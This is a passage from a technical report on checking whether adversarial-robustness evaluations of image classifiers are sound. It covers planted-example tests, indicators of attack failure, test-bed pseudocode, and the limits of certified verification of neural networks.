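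Zimmermann and colleagues repeated this for 512 CIFAR-10 images per defence. The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and they set the pass mark at 0.95. They also tried random images in place of the attack to check that the test wasn't too easy. A score of 0.97 is convincing if random images succeed 5% of the time, but not if they succeed 90% of the time.

The test can also be too hard, so that even a good attack fails. The recommended procedure is to start with the hardest settings and ease them until the attack almost always succeeds. Because the tester is then choosing settings that let the attack pass, the comparison with random images is essential. For one defence, making the test harder lowered the scores of two attacks that had left it with 32.3% and 8.2% robust accuracy. A third attack, which had reduced robust accuracy to 0.7%, kept a perfect score.

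#### Two tests for detectors

If a defence includes a detector, an attack has to pass two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted image must be one the detector accepts. But the detector may reject almost nothing in this artificial problem, so an attack that ignores the detector could still pass. The inverted version therefore plants an image that the detector rejects and requires the attack to find a rejected image.

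#### Eleven of thirteen evaluations fail

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven failed. Researchers had already broken most of these defences and the sample was far from random, so this 85% failure rate can't be taken as the rate for all evaluations.

The two defences that nobody had broken are better evidence that the test is useful. One had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but the attack used to evaluate it scored only 0.04. Zimmermann and colleagues investigated the low score and found a bug in the evaluation code, which let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After they fixed it and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0 and robust accuracy fell to 1% or less. The other defence was a detector, which its designers' attack did not take into account.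 That attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack tried to move each image away from the label the classifier had predicted rather than away from the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test can't reveal this error, because the modified classifier always labels the starting image correctly. In the other, random images succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

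Four of the improved attacks also failed the test even though they had broken the defences they targeted. A low score therefore means that a stronger attack probably exists, but the current attack may still be strong enough to show that a defence doesn't work.

### Six indicators of attack failure

The planted example works with any kind of attack, but a low score doesn't explain what went wrong. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, look inside gradient-based attacks for six specific problems, each with a suggested repair:

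| Indicator | What triggers it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the code can't compute it | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the image alter the loss by 10% or more on average | EOT |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that isn't one | Return the best image |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement | More steps or a different step size |
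| Transfer failure | The image fools the model the attack used but not the real defence | A loss and target that cover the whole defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | A different loss |

Suppose an attack tries to lower its loss, and the lowest value so far falls from 5 at the start to 1.2 after 90 steps and 1.0 after 100. The last ten steps account for 0.2 of the total improvement of 4, or 5%, so the attack needs more steps.

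The order of the checks saves computation. Before running the attack, the tester looks for missing gradients and unstable predictions on about ten images. After the attack, the tester checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. If the attack still fails and none of these explains why, the tester reruns it on a few images with an unlimited budget.

Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to seven defences, with 100 images each. The third column gives the better result from two versions of APGD:

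| Defence | Original attack | APGD | Repaired attack | Main repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 0% | 1% | Logits instead of softmax |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 28% | 9% | EOT, best image, more steps |
| Random image transformations | 32% | 12% | 0% | EOT, best image, more steps |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 100 steps instead of 10 |
| A detector from "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" | 77% | 3% | 1% | More steps, sign of the gradient |
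| JPEG compression with a layer that distorts gradients | 74% | 51% | 1% | BPDA, high-confidence examples |
| Deep neural rejection, a detector | 75% | 2% | 3% | More steps, avoid the "reject" class |

APGD was enough for four of the seven defences. The repairs made the most difference where gradients were noisy or unavailable. For k-winners-take-all, two indicators were still active after the repairs, correctly showing that the attack was still too weak. Tramèr and colleagues had reduced this defence's accuracy under attack to 0% with many more samples per step.

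Pintor and colleagues found the silent success bug in the versions of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and TorchAttacks they examined. The PGD code in these libraries returned the last image instead of the best one, so any robust accuracy measured with it may be too high.

They also ran APGD on six newer defences that had published robustness results. For each defence, the unlimited attack failed on at least two of ten images, so they called all six evaluations unreliable. That conclusion goes too far, because an attack that gets stuck far from the original image may still work well within 8/255. The indicator is a reason to try another loss, but it isn't evidence that the published figures are wrong.

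### Running the checks in a test-bed

A modular test-bed is well suited to these checks, because each one runs an existing module with a different setting or target. The code below runs them on a small sample for every pair of a defence and a gradient-based attack. `acc` returns robust accuracy, and `eps` and `N` are the budget and number of steps in the main experiment:

```
for name in defences:
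    defended = load_defence(name)
    planted  = plant_examples(defended, sample)

    for attack in gradient_attacks_for(name):
        a = acc(attack, defended, eps, N)

        warn if gradient_missing(defended) or loss_unstable(defended)
        warn if acc(attack, defended, eps, 2*N)     < a   # not converged
        warn if acc(attack, defended, 2*eps, N)     > a   # budget
        warn if acc(attack, defended, unlimited, N) > 0
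        warn if acc(fgsm, defended, eps, 1)         < a
        warn if acc(square, defended, eps, 5000)    < a
        warn if success_rate(attack, planted, eps, N) < 0.95
```

The comparisons need a small tolerance for attacks whose results vary between runs. The test-bed should not compare black-box attacks with FGSM, since they may do worse even when they work correctly, but it can still run the planted test on them.

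Suppose the main experiment runs 100 steps of PGD on each of 1,000 images, for a total of 100,000 steps, and the checks use 100 images. Rerunning PGD with twice as many steps per image takes 20,000 steps, and testing the two larger budgets takes another 20,000. The planted test takes 100,000 forward passes to build the classifiers and 10,000 steps to attack them. The Square Attack needs the most computation, up to 500,000 forward passes, but the test-bed can limit it to images on which PGD failed.

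The planted test would also detect this report's central mistake, which is aiming an attack at the wrong classifier. If the test-bed sends every query to the base classifier, the attack never uses the planted classifier's outputs and should do little better than chance. The transfer indicator reveals the same mistake without any new attacks. ManiGen fooled Liu and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 classifier on every image, but MagNet handled 46.9% of the same images correctly, so the indicator would be active for those images. Both checks are for finding useless attacks, so the retrained control described earlier is still needed to find a useless defence.

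Some tools already automate part of this check. Pintor and colleagues note that AutoAttack warns about randomness and zero gradients, and that RobustBench flags a model if the Square Attack beats the gradient attacks. Talluri reports that Auto-ART's screening was right about gradient masking in 92% of the cases it flagged. That figure doesn't measure how many masked defences the screening misses, which matters more to a tester who has just measured a high robust accuracy.

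The planted test is the hardest to automate because it has to replace the defence's last layer. Zimmermann and colleagues had to adapt it for an ensemble and for a classifier that compares features with fixed class prototypes. They say adapting it to some other designs may be difficult or impossible. Test-bed maintainers could ask anyone who contributes a defence to also supply a version with planted examples.

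### What a pass leaves open, and what a certificate adds

An attack can pass every check and still miss adversarial examples. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to make mistakes at particular points within the budget and to resist PGD everywhere else. They then searched for the 260 planted mistakes with AutoAttack and with PGD using 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps, and failed to find 206 of them. In the two networks where they measured the distance, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 from an image that the network labelled correctly, compared with budgets of 0.2 and 0.5, so the regions containing mistakes were tiny. These networks are artificial, but ordinary adversarial training also removes the mistakes that an attack can find and leaves the others.

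Certified bounds avoid this problem because they don't depend on finding anything. A program called a verifier tries to prove that the correct class keeps the highest logit for every image within a stated budget. If the proof succeeds, no attack within that budget can work, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. For any set of test images,

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

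If a verifier certifies 40 of 100 images and an attack fools the classifier on 45, the other 15 are unresolved, so robust accuracy is between 40% and 55%.

A simple verifier tracks the range of values that each part of the network can take. Suppose a network with one pixel $x$ computes $a = x$ and $b = x$, and the margin of the correct class is $a - b + 0.1$. The margin is always 0.1, so the network is perfectly robust. If $x$ can lie between 0.4 and 0.6, a verifier that treats $a$ and $b$ separately gets a lower bound of $0.4 - 0.6 + 0.1 = -0.1$ on the margin, which is too low to prove robustness. If it splits the range into four pieces of width 0.05, the lower bound in each piece is $-0.05 + 0.1 = 0.05$, which is positive, so the proof succeeds. The best current verifiers use tighter bounds but also split difficult problems into pieces, and the number of pieces can grow very quickly with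 the size of the network.

Certification is therefore still limited to fairly small networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that includes CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, trained with a method meant to make certification easier. Even so, the ten problems for each network include three that a leading verifier hadn't solved in 1,000 seconds. A defence like DiffPure, which runs a large random computation for each image, is probably far beyond what such tools can certify.

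Verifiers can also have bugs. Three well-known verifiers "proved" that some of Zhou and colleagues' networks were robust despite the planted mistakes. In two of them, the bug came from a shared library that assumed a particular setting for one type of layer and gave wrong answers for any other setting. The library's developers have since fixed it. The team behind one of the three verifiers, α,β-CROWN, proposed a similar set of problems for the annual verification competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) states that every problem in the set has a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably reveals a bug. In the main track of the 2026 competition, the winning tool solved 3,164 problems and gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample, while another tool gave 94 such answers.

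Rounding is a more basic difficulty. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round every intermediate result, so an image very close to the boundary between two classes can get different labels on different machines. Ladner and colleagues specified which software version decides such cases, which makes the decision repeatable but doesn't remove the problem.

Even a correct certificate covers only the test images that the verifier examined, and Carlini and colleagues point out that it proves nothing about new images that users submit. It also holds only for the stated distance and budget, so a certificate for $L_\infty$ changes of 8/255 doesn't cover a rotation of a few degrees.
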